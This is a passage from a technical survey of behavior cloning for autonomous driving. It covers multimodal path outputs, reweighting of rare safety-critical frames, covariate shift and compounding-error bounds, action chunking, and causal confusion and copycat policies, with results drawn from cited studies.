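−ln Σₖ πₖ · N(y | μₖ, σₖ²)

where πₖ is the probability of candidate k, μₖ its path, σₖ² its variance and N the normal distribution. For the stopped car, the network can put one candidate on each side with a probability of one half. The car then follows the candidate with the higher probability, so it goes around the obstacle. In one of their simulated overtakes, the two candidates were to move back into the lane at once or to stay out a little longer, and both were reasonable.

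A *discretized* output, as in *Alpamayo-R1*, predicts a probability for each bin in a set. Left and right fall into different bins, so the network does not have to average them. But the bins need a fixed range, and one chosen to suit nearly all driving could cut off a violent maneuver. After predicting a base path, Ma and colleagues' model corrects each position with one of 401 steps per direction, up to 5 meters forward or back and 3 meters sideways. In about 0.4% of their training scenes, the recorded path needed a larger correction. Doubling the forward range halved this share but made the steps coarser. Ma and colleagues do not report what happened in those scenes.

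*Diffusion* models and the closely related flow-matching models turn random noise into a path over several steps. *FlowDrive* (Wang, Taş and colleagues, 2025) mixes a noise sample z with a recorded path x to get (1 − t)z + tx, and trains the network to predict x − z, the direction from the noise to the path. The loss is still a squared error, so the network still learns an average. At t = 0, that average points between the two swerves. As t grows, a mixed sample on the left is increasingly likely to come from a path that ends on the left, so the average direction there points left. Different noise samples therefore end up on different sides.

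None of these outputs solves the problem in the braking example. A network with bins would put 99% on no braking and 1% on braking at 8 m/s², which matches the log. If the car always takes the most likely bin, it never brakes. If it samples a bin according to these probabilities, then in 10,000 such scenes, 100 of which call for braking, it will brake on average in one of those 100 and in 99 of the other 9,900.

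Models that generate paths do not make up for missing examples. Wang and colleagues found that single paths from their model often varied too little sideways, even where changing lanes would have scored better. To get overtaking paths, they push the half-formed path sideways during generation. Their full system generates 30 candidates this way and picks one with a rule-based scorer, so the consequences of a maneuver affect the choice through the scorer, not through imitation.

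Researchers tested whether driving models benefit from rebalanced training data. In a million samples from nuPlan, a large driving dataset and benchmark, about 350,000 might show a simple stationary scene and only about one a lane change with a vehicle ahead. They grouped the recorded paths into 20 clusters by shape and sampled the rare clusters more often. In closed-loop tests with reactive traffic, their model's score rose from 81.91 to 85.37 out of 100, and an existing diffusion planner's rose from 82.38 to 84.86.

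The same change raised their model's score from 31.4 to 37.0 on interPlan, which adds hazards such as pedestrians who suddenly step into the road. This benchmark comes closer to testing evasive maneuvers, though its score also covers progress and comfort. So even a model that can represent several actions does better when the rare ones appear more often in training.

### The curse of rarity

Rare frames also make the gradient noisy. Let ρ be the share of frames that are safety-critical. The factor of 1/ρ from Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" follows from a short proof that compares two ways to estimate the gradient from n random frames. Let Y be the gradient from one frame for one of the network's weights. The usual estimate averages Y over all n frames. The other sets Y to zero on every ordinary frame before averaging over the same n frames.

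The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Ordinary frames cancel out.** Their gradients average to zero, so both estimates have the same mean μ.
- **Critical frames have gradients of typical size.** The average of Y² is the same on critical frames as on all frames.

The second assumption means that the critical frames contribute ρ · E[Y²] to the average of Y². The variance per frame of the second estimate is therefore

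ρ · E[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ · (E[Y²] − μ²)

The bracket on the right is the per-frame variance of the usual estimate, so the usual estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other one. If one frame in 100,000 is critical, the usual estimate's variance is at least 100,000 times as large.

Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, but the result depends heavily on the second. If gradients on ordinary frames are typically s times as large as on critical frames, the factor is about 1 + s²/ρ. In the opening example, the loss on evasive frames was 100 times the ordinary loss. Under squared error, the errors on those frames would be about ten times as large, and the gradients would be roughly ten times as large too. That puts s at about 0.1, which lowers the factor from 100,000 to about 1,000. If s is 0.01, as might happen later in training, the factor is about 11.

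The second estimate ignores ordinary frames but still draws its frames at random, so with a batch of 128 it would usually be zero. The theorem therefore does not show that ignoring ordinary frames would solve the problem. To get a steady signal, a developer has to find the critical frames and use them more often.

### Giving rare frames more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on selected frames by a number above 1. Oversampling draws those frames more often, which has much the same effect. Extra weight speeds up learning. It doesn't change the best action if the policy can tell the scenes apart, but it does if the policy can't and the weights depend on what the driver did. In the braking example, a weight of 15 on the one scene with braking raises the best prediction from 0.08 to 1.05 m/s². The car then slows noticeably in all 100 scenes, so the weight accounts only crudely for the higher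 stakes of the scene that needed braking.

An early example comes from Glassner and colleagues, then at General Motors in Israel. They borrowed a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases:

CVaR = E[ℓ | ℓ > ν]

Here ν is the threshold that separates the worst cases, in this paper the worst 10%, from the rest. The software runs a batch through the network, finds the frames above the threshold and computes the gradient only from those. The test used TORCS, a racing simulator, for highway driving with parked cars as obstacles. One extra pass over the data with this loss cut the collision rate from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero but slightly increased errors on easy frames.

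The reported test driving covered more than 480 miles, over which the earlier rate would have produced about four collisions, so the improvement is probably real. But other changes had already reduced the collision rate from 183 per 100 miles, and all the obstacles were stationary. The method also helps less with very rare events. Training on the worst 10% of frames can raise the weight of any one frame at most tenfold, so evasive maneuvers would go from one frame in 100,000 to at most one in 10,000. The worst 10% would also include frames where the driver did something unpredictable for no good reason.

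Waymo's experiment with predicted difficulty avoids that last problem because it doesn't select segments by prediction error. Bronstein and colleagues trained the difficulty model on about 5,600 simulated collisions and near misses and 80,000 uneventful simulations. The model takes a compact summary of two top-down images of the recording, one showing the car's path and the other showing the road and other traffic. They then split the log into tenths by predicted difficulty and gave each tenth its own sampling rate. In one version, the hardest tenth supplied about 57% of the training segments, and the agent collided in 1.17% of test segments, compared with 1.50% when it was trained on a random tenth of the log.

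Another test in the same paper helps explain why this works. Bronstein and colleagues set the sampling rates by the agent's own loss during training. In an aggressive version, the hardest tenth soon supplied at least 75% of the segments, and the agent collided in 1.06% of test segments. When they repeated the run but scaled each segment's loss to cancel out the oversampling, so that the objective was again the plain average over the log, collisions rose to 1.99%. In a milder version, the same change raised collisions from 1.32% to 1.63%.

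The agent did better when hard segments also counted for more in the objective than when it only encountered them more often. Part of the difference may come from the correction, which makes training noisier by giving large weights to the few easy segments that remain. The result may also not carry over fully to pure cloning, because cloning was only part of this agent's training.

Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, a paper from Qualcomm in August 2026, set the weights by fixed rules. Their policy uses a small language model to combine camera images with the car's recent motion and route. A training example gets extra weight if the recorded car does any of the following in the next five seconds:

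- slows by more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second
- brakes harder than 3 m/s² at any moment
- loses more than 30% of its speed

Similar rules cover pulling away from a stop and strong acceleration. Rarer events get larger weights, up to a limit of 15. The software then rescales the weights to average 1, because otherwise they would also act like a larger learning rate. Separately, the team added outputs that predict the traffic light's state and the stop line's position.

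The path error below is the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths over three seconds. Overshoot means the predicted path crosses the stop line at a red light when the driver stayed behind it.

| Training | Path error at lights or stop lines (m) | Path error elsewhere (m) | Red-light overshoot | False stops at green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.274 | 0.268 | 7.3% | 3.2% |
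| Reweighting only | 0.264 | 0.259 | not measured | not measured |
| Added outputs only | 0.255 | 0.252 | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Both | 0.247 | 0.241 | 6.8% | 3.9% |

Reweighting alone reduced the path error by 3 to 4%. We can't attribute the fall in red-light overshoot to reweighting, because the added outputs produced the same fall without it. With both changes, the error over five seconds fell by about 10% overall and by only slightly more, 12 to 13%, on the examples the weighting targets, where the driver was about to slow down. These results are all open-loop and lack error margins, so they don't show whether the policy would avoid more collisions.

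The rules also apply to many frames that aren't from emergencies. About 1.5% of the frames met the hard-braking rule. At the near-crash rate in the 100-Car Study, only about one frame in 29,000 would fall within a two-second evasive maneuver or the five seconds before it. If the driving in the two datasets is comparable, frames from firm but ordinary stops outnumber frames from emergencies by several hundred to one among those that get this weight.

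The newest of these schemes, in *CARE-Drive*, weights each scene by the outcome of the policy's path rather than by the driver's action. After each pass over the data, Ma and colleagues score the policy's path in every training scene for safety, progress and comfort. If it scores more than one point below the recorded path, the scene counts double in the next pass. This raised the NAVSIM score of the base path from 85.86 to 86.46 in a single training run. After the later correction stages, the complete system scored 0.03 points higher than an older version without the weighting, well within the margin of error. The versions also differed in other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think the early gain survived.

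Some researchers instead give extra weight to frames where the driver's action changes, mainly to discourage a policy from repeating its last action.

### Too few examples to repeat

Extra weight increases the influence of existing examples but doesn't add new ones. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each frame. Suppose a million frames include ten evasive ones, and a developer gives those ten half of the total weight. Each then has about 100,000 times the weight of an ordinary frame, and the effective sample size drops from a million to about 40. At ten frames per second, the ten frames could all come from one second of a single maneuver, which would make them barely more informative than one example.

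A large network can easily memorize the few emergencies in its training data. It may learn to brake for a white van on one street in low sun, and the training loss would be as low as if it had learned to brake for vehicles that pull out. The mistake would show up only in tests on emergencies kept out of training, and setting some aside leaves even fewer to learn from.

*SAIL* (2026), a trajectory prediction method, addresses the case where a rare event occurs only once in the training set. It creates extra versions of the recorded path, for example by shifting the whole path by a random amount, so that the network learns the maneuver's shape rather than its exact coordinates. This removes one irrelevant detail that the network could memorize, but every version still comes from the same event.

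Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of groups matters. When they sampled by labeled scenario type instead of path shape, the score fell from 81.91 to 80.08, below the score with no rebalancing. With weights strictly inverse to frequency, the single example of a lane change with a vehicle ahead would appear in training as often as all 350,000 stationary scenes combined. Wang and colleagues found that sampling by scenario type mostly boosted other common path shapes, which may be enough to explain the lower score. They do not attribute it to overfitting.

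Training too heavily on hard cases can also make ordinary driving worse. Bronstein and colleagues' agent trained on only the hardest 1% of segments left the road in 0.99% of tests, compared with 0.67% for the agent trained on a random tenth. Training on both the hardest and easiest tenths of the log worked much better. That agent collided in 1.28% of tests and left the road in 0.65%.

Liu and Feng estimate that existing rebalancing methods for perception can usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, whereas safety-critical perception in driving often involves imbalances of more than a million to 1. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues note that reweighting cannot produce a behavior that is missing from the log.

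## Covariate shift and the missing recoveries

A cloned policy's predictions are never perfect, so it drifts into states that no recorded driver visited and needs examples of how to recover. Logs of human driving lack these examples, and reweighting the logs cannot supply them.

### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a cloned policy drives down a straight lane at 12 meters per second and makes ten decisions per second. The lane leaves 80 centimeters of room on each side of the car. In the recordings, drivers always stayed within 30 centimeters of the center.

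1. The policy steers slightly wrong, which leaves the car pointing half a degree to the left. An error this small barely affects the training loss.
2. The car now moves about 1 centimeter to the left with every decision. After three seconds, it is 30 centimeters off center, as far as any recorded driver went.
3. The lane lines start to appear in the camera image at positions that no training frame contains. A human would steer right. The network has no example of this, so its output depends on how it happens to extrapolate. It may well steer straight ahead, as drivers did in most of the frames that look similar.
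4. The car keeps drifting, the images become less familiar and the predictions get worse. Even if the drift gets no faster, the car reaches the lane line after eight seconds.

Covariates are the inputs to a prediction, and *covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy's own driving leads to. Other machine-learning systems also face shifts, such as when a camera system trained in summer is used in winter, but a driving policy's own outputs change its later inputs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) identifies this feedback as the cause of the shift.

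How far the car drifts depends mostly on how the policy responds to an existing offset. Let xₜ be the distance from the lane center after t decisions, w the new error that each decision adds, and a the fraction of the old offset that remains after the policy's correction:

xₜ₊₁ = a · xₜ + w

The table starts from the center of the lane, with w at 1 centimeter.

| Policy's response to an offset | a | Offset after 3 seconds | Offset after 10 seconds |
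|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a fifth of it with each decision | 0.8 | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Ignores it | 1 | 30 cm | 1 m |
| Steers slightly further away | 1.05 | 66 cm | 26 m |

The policy in the last row crosses the lane line after 3.3 seconds. All three policies make the same error when the car is centered. The more closely the recorded drivers kept to the center, the harder it is to tell from the log which one a developer has trained.

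### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of this kind can make the cost of a drive grow with the square of its length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the share of them in which it picks a different action from the expert. Each step of the drive has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. If J is the expected total cost over T steps, π the policy and π* the expert, then

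J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The proof follows the drive up to the policy's first mistake:

- Until then, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. The car is therefore in a state the expert would have reached, and the error rate measured on the expert's states still applies.
- If the error rate at step t is εₜ, the probability that the first mistake happens at that step is at most εₜ.
- After the mistake, the car may be anywhere, and nothing limits the policy's error rate there. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T − t + 1.
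- The total is at most Σₜ εₜ · (T − t + 1). Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, and the εₜ add up to Tε, the total cannot exceed T · Tε, or T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps (ten seconds of driving in the lane example), the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

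Both the bound and the assumption behind it are pessimistic. The figure of 10 allows for all the mistakes to come at the start of the drive. If they are equally likely at every step, about 9.5% of drives contain a mistake, which spoils 51 steps on average, so the expected number of spoiled steps per drive is 4.9. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) derive the quadratic growth in this way in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* and add that the number of spoiled steps can never exceed T. For a one-minute drive at 20 decisions per second and an error rate of 0.001, T is 1,200 and T²ε is 1,440, so the bound is above the maximum and no longer guarantees anything.

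Errors do compound like this in some tasks. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next prediction. A mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. Their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes for the same ε and T.

Ross and Bagnell's example shows how much damage a given error rate can do, but behavior cloning would not have that error rate there. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning learns to copy the expert in that example perfectly from a single demonstration.

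However, they constructed problems in which no method can avoid quadratic growth. After N demonstrations in a world with S states, the expected extra cost is at least proportional to S·T²/N. In states that no demonstration visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. If it knows where each action leads, the extra cost can be guaranteed to grow no faster than T^1.5.

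In lane keeping, errors usually do far less harm than in the worst case. Kieto's CARLA policy almost never matched the recorded steering value exactly, so its error rate was close to 1 if every mismatch counts as an error. If the car could not have recovered from any mistake, it would have left the road almost immediately. It drove for hours, probably in part because its training data included small corrections.

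Ross and colleagues measure how recoverable a mistake is by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an empty, straight road, u is small, but beside a truck it may be as large as T. If the policy has an error rate of ε on the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, which is only 0.2 in the example when u is 2. But behavior cloning minimizes the error on the expert's states, which is why DAgger, covered later, collects expert actions in the learner's states.

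### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Quadratic growth became a standard argument for methods that consult the expert during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged that argument in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that ordinary behavior cloning can avoid quadratic growth if it uses the *logarithmic loss*. This loss is −ln of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, summed over all the steps of a drive. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, minimizing the loss favors the policy that makes the recorded drives most likely as whole sequences.

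With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded drives, R is the largest possible total reward for a drive, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear directly, but if the reward for each step can be as high as 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows linearly with T, rather than quadratically as in the older analysis.

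The result has four conditions:

- The set of available policies includes the expert's, so some setting of the network's weights reproduces the expert exactly.
- The expert is deterministic and always responds to the same state in the same way.
- One network handles every time step. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would grow with T and bring back the extra factor.
- The total reward of a drive has a fixed limit, R.

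The earlier numbers help explain why this works. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 makes a mistake in about 9.5% of 100-step drives. But 100 recorded drives contain 10,000 decisions. If mistakes occur at random, the probability that the policy matches the expert on all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Training would almost certainly choose the expert's policy over it, because the expert's policy matches every decision.

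A flawed policy can remain after training only if it makes mistakes in very few drives, so few drives are affected. The share of drives with at least one mistake is the same whether the policy is tested on the expert's drives or its own, because the two are identical until the first mistake. The proof can therefore go from recorded drives to the policy's own without another factor of T. The T²ε inequality still holds, but under these conditions ε falls as drives get longer, because scattered mistakes are more likely to be detected in training.

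Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall did not grow with the horizon. They also built a toy driving task in which a car moves forward through a grid and can stay in its lane or move left or right to avoid obstacles. Performance on this task got slightly worse over longer drives, which they attribute to the more complex policy those drives require. In all these tests, the imitator had the same network design as a deterministic expert, which ensured that the first two conditions held.

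Human driving satisfies neither condition well. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed that drivers respond differently to the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that with a random expert and a reward at every step, the number of recorded drives needed can again grow as T², even for methods that consult the expert. The number grows only linearly if no single action can change the outcome by much.

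The first condition fails whenever the driver acts on information the policy lacks, such as something seen in the mirror or the memory of a cyclist passed ten seconds earlier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, known as misspecification. It compares a policy's drives with the expert's using the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Even if the best available policy is very close to the expert, training with the logarithmic loss can pick a policy whose distance is about T times as large. Any objective that adds up losses step by step has the same weakness in the worst case. There is a method that avoids this weakness, but it is impractical to compute.

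Replacing the human with a program solves only part of the problem. The teacher program in *DriveZero* could be deterministic, but it has information that a camera-only policy lacks, so the policy may be unable to reproduce the teacher's actions.

### Steering is a continuous action

All the results so far count an action as an error unless it exactly matches the expert's. This works for a choice between left and right, but not for a steering angle, where 0.0131 instead of 0.0130 would be an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the problem is fundamental. In a simple case, n exact samples of an unknown function are enough to learn it to within about 1/n, yet the learned values may almost never be exactly right. The error rate ε is then 1 no matter how much data there is, and the quadratic bound is useless.

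With continuous actions, the effect of an error depends on its size and on whether later driving shrinks or amplifies it. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems that are *stable* both with the expert in control and with nobody in control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. They also assume that the expert is deterministic and that its actions change smoothly with the state.

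Even so, they prove that there are problems of this kind in which a policy can fit the demonstrations with a small error e, yet will have an error of at least about 1.05^T · e when it acts for itself. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy's output can change. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds for any method that learns only from demonstrations, as long as it produces a *simple* policy, which has three properties:

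- Its output changes smoothly with the state.
- It uses only the current state.
- Any random noise in its actions is the same in every state.

The proof uses two systems with different experts whose demonstrations look identical. The demonstrations don't show how either expert responds to a small offset in one particular direction. With one choice of constants, each step multiplies such an offset by 1.2 + k in the first system and by k − 0.95 in the second, where k is the strength of the policy's correction. The first expert uses k = −1.2, which removes the offset in one step. In the second system, the same correction would reverse the offset and more than double it at each step.

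A learner that can't tell the two systems apart has to choose a single value of k. The best compromise is −0.125, which makes the offset grow by 7.5% per step in both. Doing nothing would be safe in either system but would not match the expert on the recorded states. A policy with memory could do better, because it could observe the effect of its first correction and adjust the next one.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated such a system. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the effects of random disturbances fade in a stable system.

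If the system is unstable without the expert, the growth can reach 2^T, and no policy learned from demonstrations alone, however complex, can avoid it.

Their positive result assumes that the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions around its usual path and that the expert reliably corrects disturbances. Under these assumptions, behavior cloning with a smooth policy that fits the data well has an error that grows only polynomially with T, even if the system is unstable without the expert. In the example with two systems, demonstrations that included small offsets would show which correction the expert uses. In the lane example, recordings of drivers steering back from 20 centimeters off center would show that a should be below 1.

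A developer can create some of this spread by adding noise to the expert's actions during recording. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method, which a later section covers.

### Acting on older observations

Another way to limit compounding errors is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) shows that errors can grow as 2^T over T steps when a policy chooses each action from the current state. If the policy can predict k actions ahead equally well, the growth is at most about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 100 steps and chunks of 50, that reduces the factor from about 10^30 to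 about 2,600.

The improvement comes from using older observations, which predate the policy's latest errors and so are closer to the training data. A policy that chooses a new action at every step, using an observation from k steps ago, has the same guarantee.

Lazzati and colleagues compared these policies on 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. The ordinary policy succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, the one with chunks in 89.2% and the one with delayed observations in 94.0%. Part of the gain had another cause. The human demonstrators sometimes paused before changing direction, and a policy given only the current state has no information about how long a pause has lasted.

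This remedy delays evasive maneuvers. If a policy acts on observations that are one second old, a car at 12 meters per second travels 12 meters before the policy can respond to a vehicle that pulls out. Robot arms in a benchmark rarely face anything so sudden. A driving policy can reduce the delay by predicting a long path and replacing it often, but it then loses some of the protection against drift.

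### Which assumptions fit a car

The results seem to disagree about whether errors grow linearly, quadratically or exponentially, but they measure training error differently and make different assumptions.

| Result | Training error | Main assumptions | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | How often the action differs from the expert's | None about what happens after a mistake | At most quadratic |
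| Foster and colleagues | Logarithmic loss over whole drives | Deterministic expert that the network can reproduce; one network for all steps | At most linear, with up to 1 unit of reward per step |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, negative result | Size of the error in each action | Simple policy; learner does not know how the system responds to its actions | Exponential in the worst case |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, positive result | Size of the error in each action | Well-spread expert states; expert corrects disturbances | Polynomial |

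The main difference is whether a policy can match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues assume it can, in which case it stays on the expert's path for most drives and what it would do elsewhere hardly matters. A policy with continuous actions is always slightly off the path, so its performance depends on how it responds to small offsets.

Steering and braking are continuous, which favors the second view. *Alpamayo-R1* bins its outputs, which brings it closer to the setting of Foster and colleagues. But binning rounds the expert's actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that rounding errors can also compound.

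Their exponential result doesn't fit a car very well either. It assumes the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, but engineers know quite accurately how a car responds to steering. Simchowitz and colleagues say that a learner with this knowledge could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. However, ordinary behavior cloning doesn't use this knowledge unless a developer builds it in. Many driving policies also take a short history as input, so they are not simple in the strict sense.

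With the wheel held straight on a flat road, an ordinary car keeps whatever heading error it has and drifts sideways at a steady rate, so it is neither stable nor unstable in the relevant sense. This is the middle row of the first table. After t steps the offset is t centimeters, so the offsets over 100 steps add up to 5,050 centimeters, and the sum grows with the square of the horizon. The sum is much smaller if the policy has learned even a weak correction, and much larger if it corrects in the wrong direction.

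When the policy predicts a path and a separate controller does the steering, the controller corrects some of the errors in following the path. But the path usually starts from the car's current position, so if the car is 50 centimeters off center and the policy predicts a path parallel to the lane, the controller will keep the car there.

On this evidence, a good fit to the log doesn't rule out exponential error growth, but such growth is probably not what happens in everyday lane keeping. Coverage of situations near the expert's usual path matters more than the number of hours. A thousand more hours of well-centered driving may teach a policy less about recovery than a few hours that include small offsets and the driver's corrections.

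Reweighting could correct the shift only where the log has some coverage. One method in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* adjusts for how much more often the learner visits a state than the expert did, which requires this ratio to be bounded. An offset of 30 centimeters is rare in the example log, so the ratio may be large but finite. The log has no frames to reweight at 60 centimeters.

### Emergencies that another road user causes

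Covariate shift explains why a cloned policy that predicts recorded driving almost perfectly may still be unable to return to its lane after drifting. Covariate shift alone does not explain why a policy fails to brake when another road user creates an emergency.

Suppose the policy starts with the recorded driver's position, speed and recent history in the earlier recording of a parked car pulling out. The expert reached this state, so there is no covariate shift. If the policy still fails to brake, the cause must be something else, such as too few examples, a loss dominated by ordinary driving or reliance on the wrong cue. Preventing drift would not change how often cars pull out in front of the policy.

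The bounds in this section are also a poor guide to such failures. If one frame in 100,000 shows an evasive maneuver, getting every such frame wrong adds only 0.00001 to ε. Because the loss at each step is at most 1, a fatal crash counts no more than spending the rest of the drive outside the lane.

Covariate shift can make an emergency worse when the policy responds late. The recorded driver slowed from 12 to 3 meters per second over about 11 meters by braking at 6 meters per second squared. Suppose this was just enough to avoid a collision. If the policy starts to brake a quarter of a second later, it must brake at about 8 meters per second squared to reach the same speed by the same point. If it starts half a second later, it needs almost 13, which is more than ordinary tires can provide, so it would have to swerve. The recording contains no example of that swerve, because the driver braked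 in time.

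## Causal confusion and the wrong cue for braking

A cloned policy may also fail to brake in an emergency because it has learned to brake in response to something that accompanies braking rather than to the hazard that causes it, an error called *causal confusion*.

### The light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Suppose engineers clone two policies from the same recordings, using the same network design. One policy is trained on images that show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard covered. Both policies fit the recordings well. On the road, the policy trained without the dashboard brakes for a pedestrian, while the other brakes only if the light is already on. Since the light comes on only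 when the car brakes, that policy never starts braking.

In this example's causal graph, the previous state and the driver's previous action together determine everything in the current image, including the pedestrian's position and the brake light. Only some of these features, such as the pedestrian's position, affect the driver's next action. The brake light doesn't affect it but still predicts it very well, because a driver who was braking for a pedestrian a twentieth of a second ago is almost certainly still braking.

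Held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake because a human was driving in those too, so the light and the braking still go together. This correlation disappears only when the policy's own actions control the light. An experimenter could find the mistake earlier by switching the light on and off by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. In the notation of causal inference, p(brake | light on) is much higher than p(brake | light off), but p(brake | do(light on)) equals p(brake | do(light off)), where "do" means that somebody sets the light regardless of what the car is doing.

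Statistical tests on the recordings may not be enough to find the true cause. A common test checks whether a feature still carries information about the next action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The irrelevant previous action carried 0.027 bits of extra information, more than either of the two true causes of the expert's action, which carried 0.013 and 0.019. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the current state, so the current state adds almost nothing new. The previous state and action also nearly determine a real car's state from one frame to the next.

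### More information, worse driving

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action.

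All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The scores of policies that didn't receive the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted held-out data more accurately but scored lower when it played.

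These tasks were designed to mislead the policy, but a driving experiment found the same pattern with an ordinary input. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) cloned the built-in driver of the video game Grand Theft Auto V from 2.5 million frames. The policies chose among nine actions, each combining a direction (left, straight or right) with a speed (fast, slow or stop). In closed-loop tests, each policy drove ten times at each of eight new locations, and the game's driver took over whenever the car got stuck for 30 seconds. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the results for two policies with the same design, only one of which also received the car's past positions.

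| Measure | With motion history | Without motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

"Perplexity" here means the average negative natural log of the probability that the policy assigned to the recorded action. The policy with motion history typically assigned that action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without it, but collided almost twice as often.

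The collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55) and both policies drove badly, so the exact ratio means little. The experiment also doesn't show what the policy with history relied on. De Haan and colleagues attribute its failures to causal confusion, but a policy with more inputs also has more that can look unfamiliar once the car leaves the expert's path. Wang and colleagues had partly guarded against that by adding noise to the expert's actions every 30 seconds, so that the data included recoveries.

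### Copycat policies

A policy can copy the previous action even if it never receives that action as an input. Two consecutive camera images show how fast the car is moving, and a few more show whether it is slowing down. Most driving policies take in a short history of images, so they have a cue equivalent to the brake light.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A *copycat policy*, which repeats the previous action, would never set off if it were driving, yet it predicts every frame of this recording correctly except the one in which the driver switches from brake to throttle.

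If clones copy their own past actions, a clone's next action should be easier to predict from its previous ones than an expert's is. Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The network's error was lower for the clone than for the expert on all six robots, and about an eighth as large on Hopper. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn lower rewards.

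Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tested driving policies more directly. At moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, they replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. A policy that responds to the road should still drive on if the road is clear. The ordinary policy that uses past images stopped in 40.88% of these cases. This is fairly strong evidence of copying, because only the apparent motion had changed.

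### When copying has the lower loss

A learning algorithm can achieve low error by copying the previous action, because drivers rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next. Chuang and colleagues measured this in CARLA100, the 100-hour dataset from the NoCrash experiment. Steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, and in 69% of frames the squared change since the previous frame was below 0.001.

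Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a condition for when cloning will prefer a copycat. Let ε_CP be the share of *changepoints*, frames in which the action changes in a way that past actions don't predict. Scale the loss so that a copycat's error is 1 on each changepoint and 0 elsewhere. Its average loss is then ε_CP. Let E be the average loss, on the same recordings, of the policy that would drive best. Cloning prefers the copycat to that policy if

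E > ε_CP

E is above zero because human actions are noisy, the network can't represent them perfectly, and the best driving isn't always the closest match to the recording.

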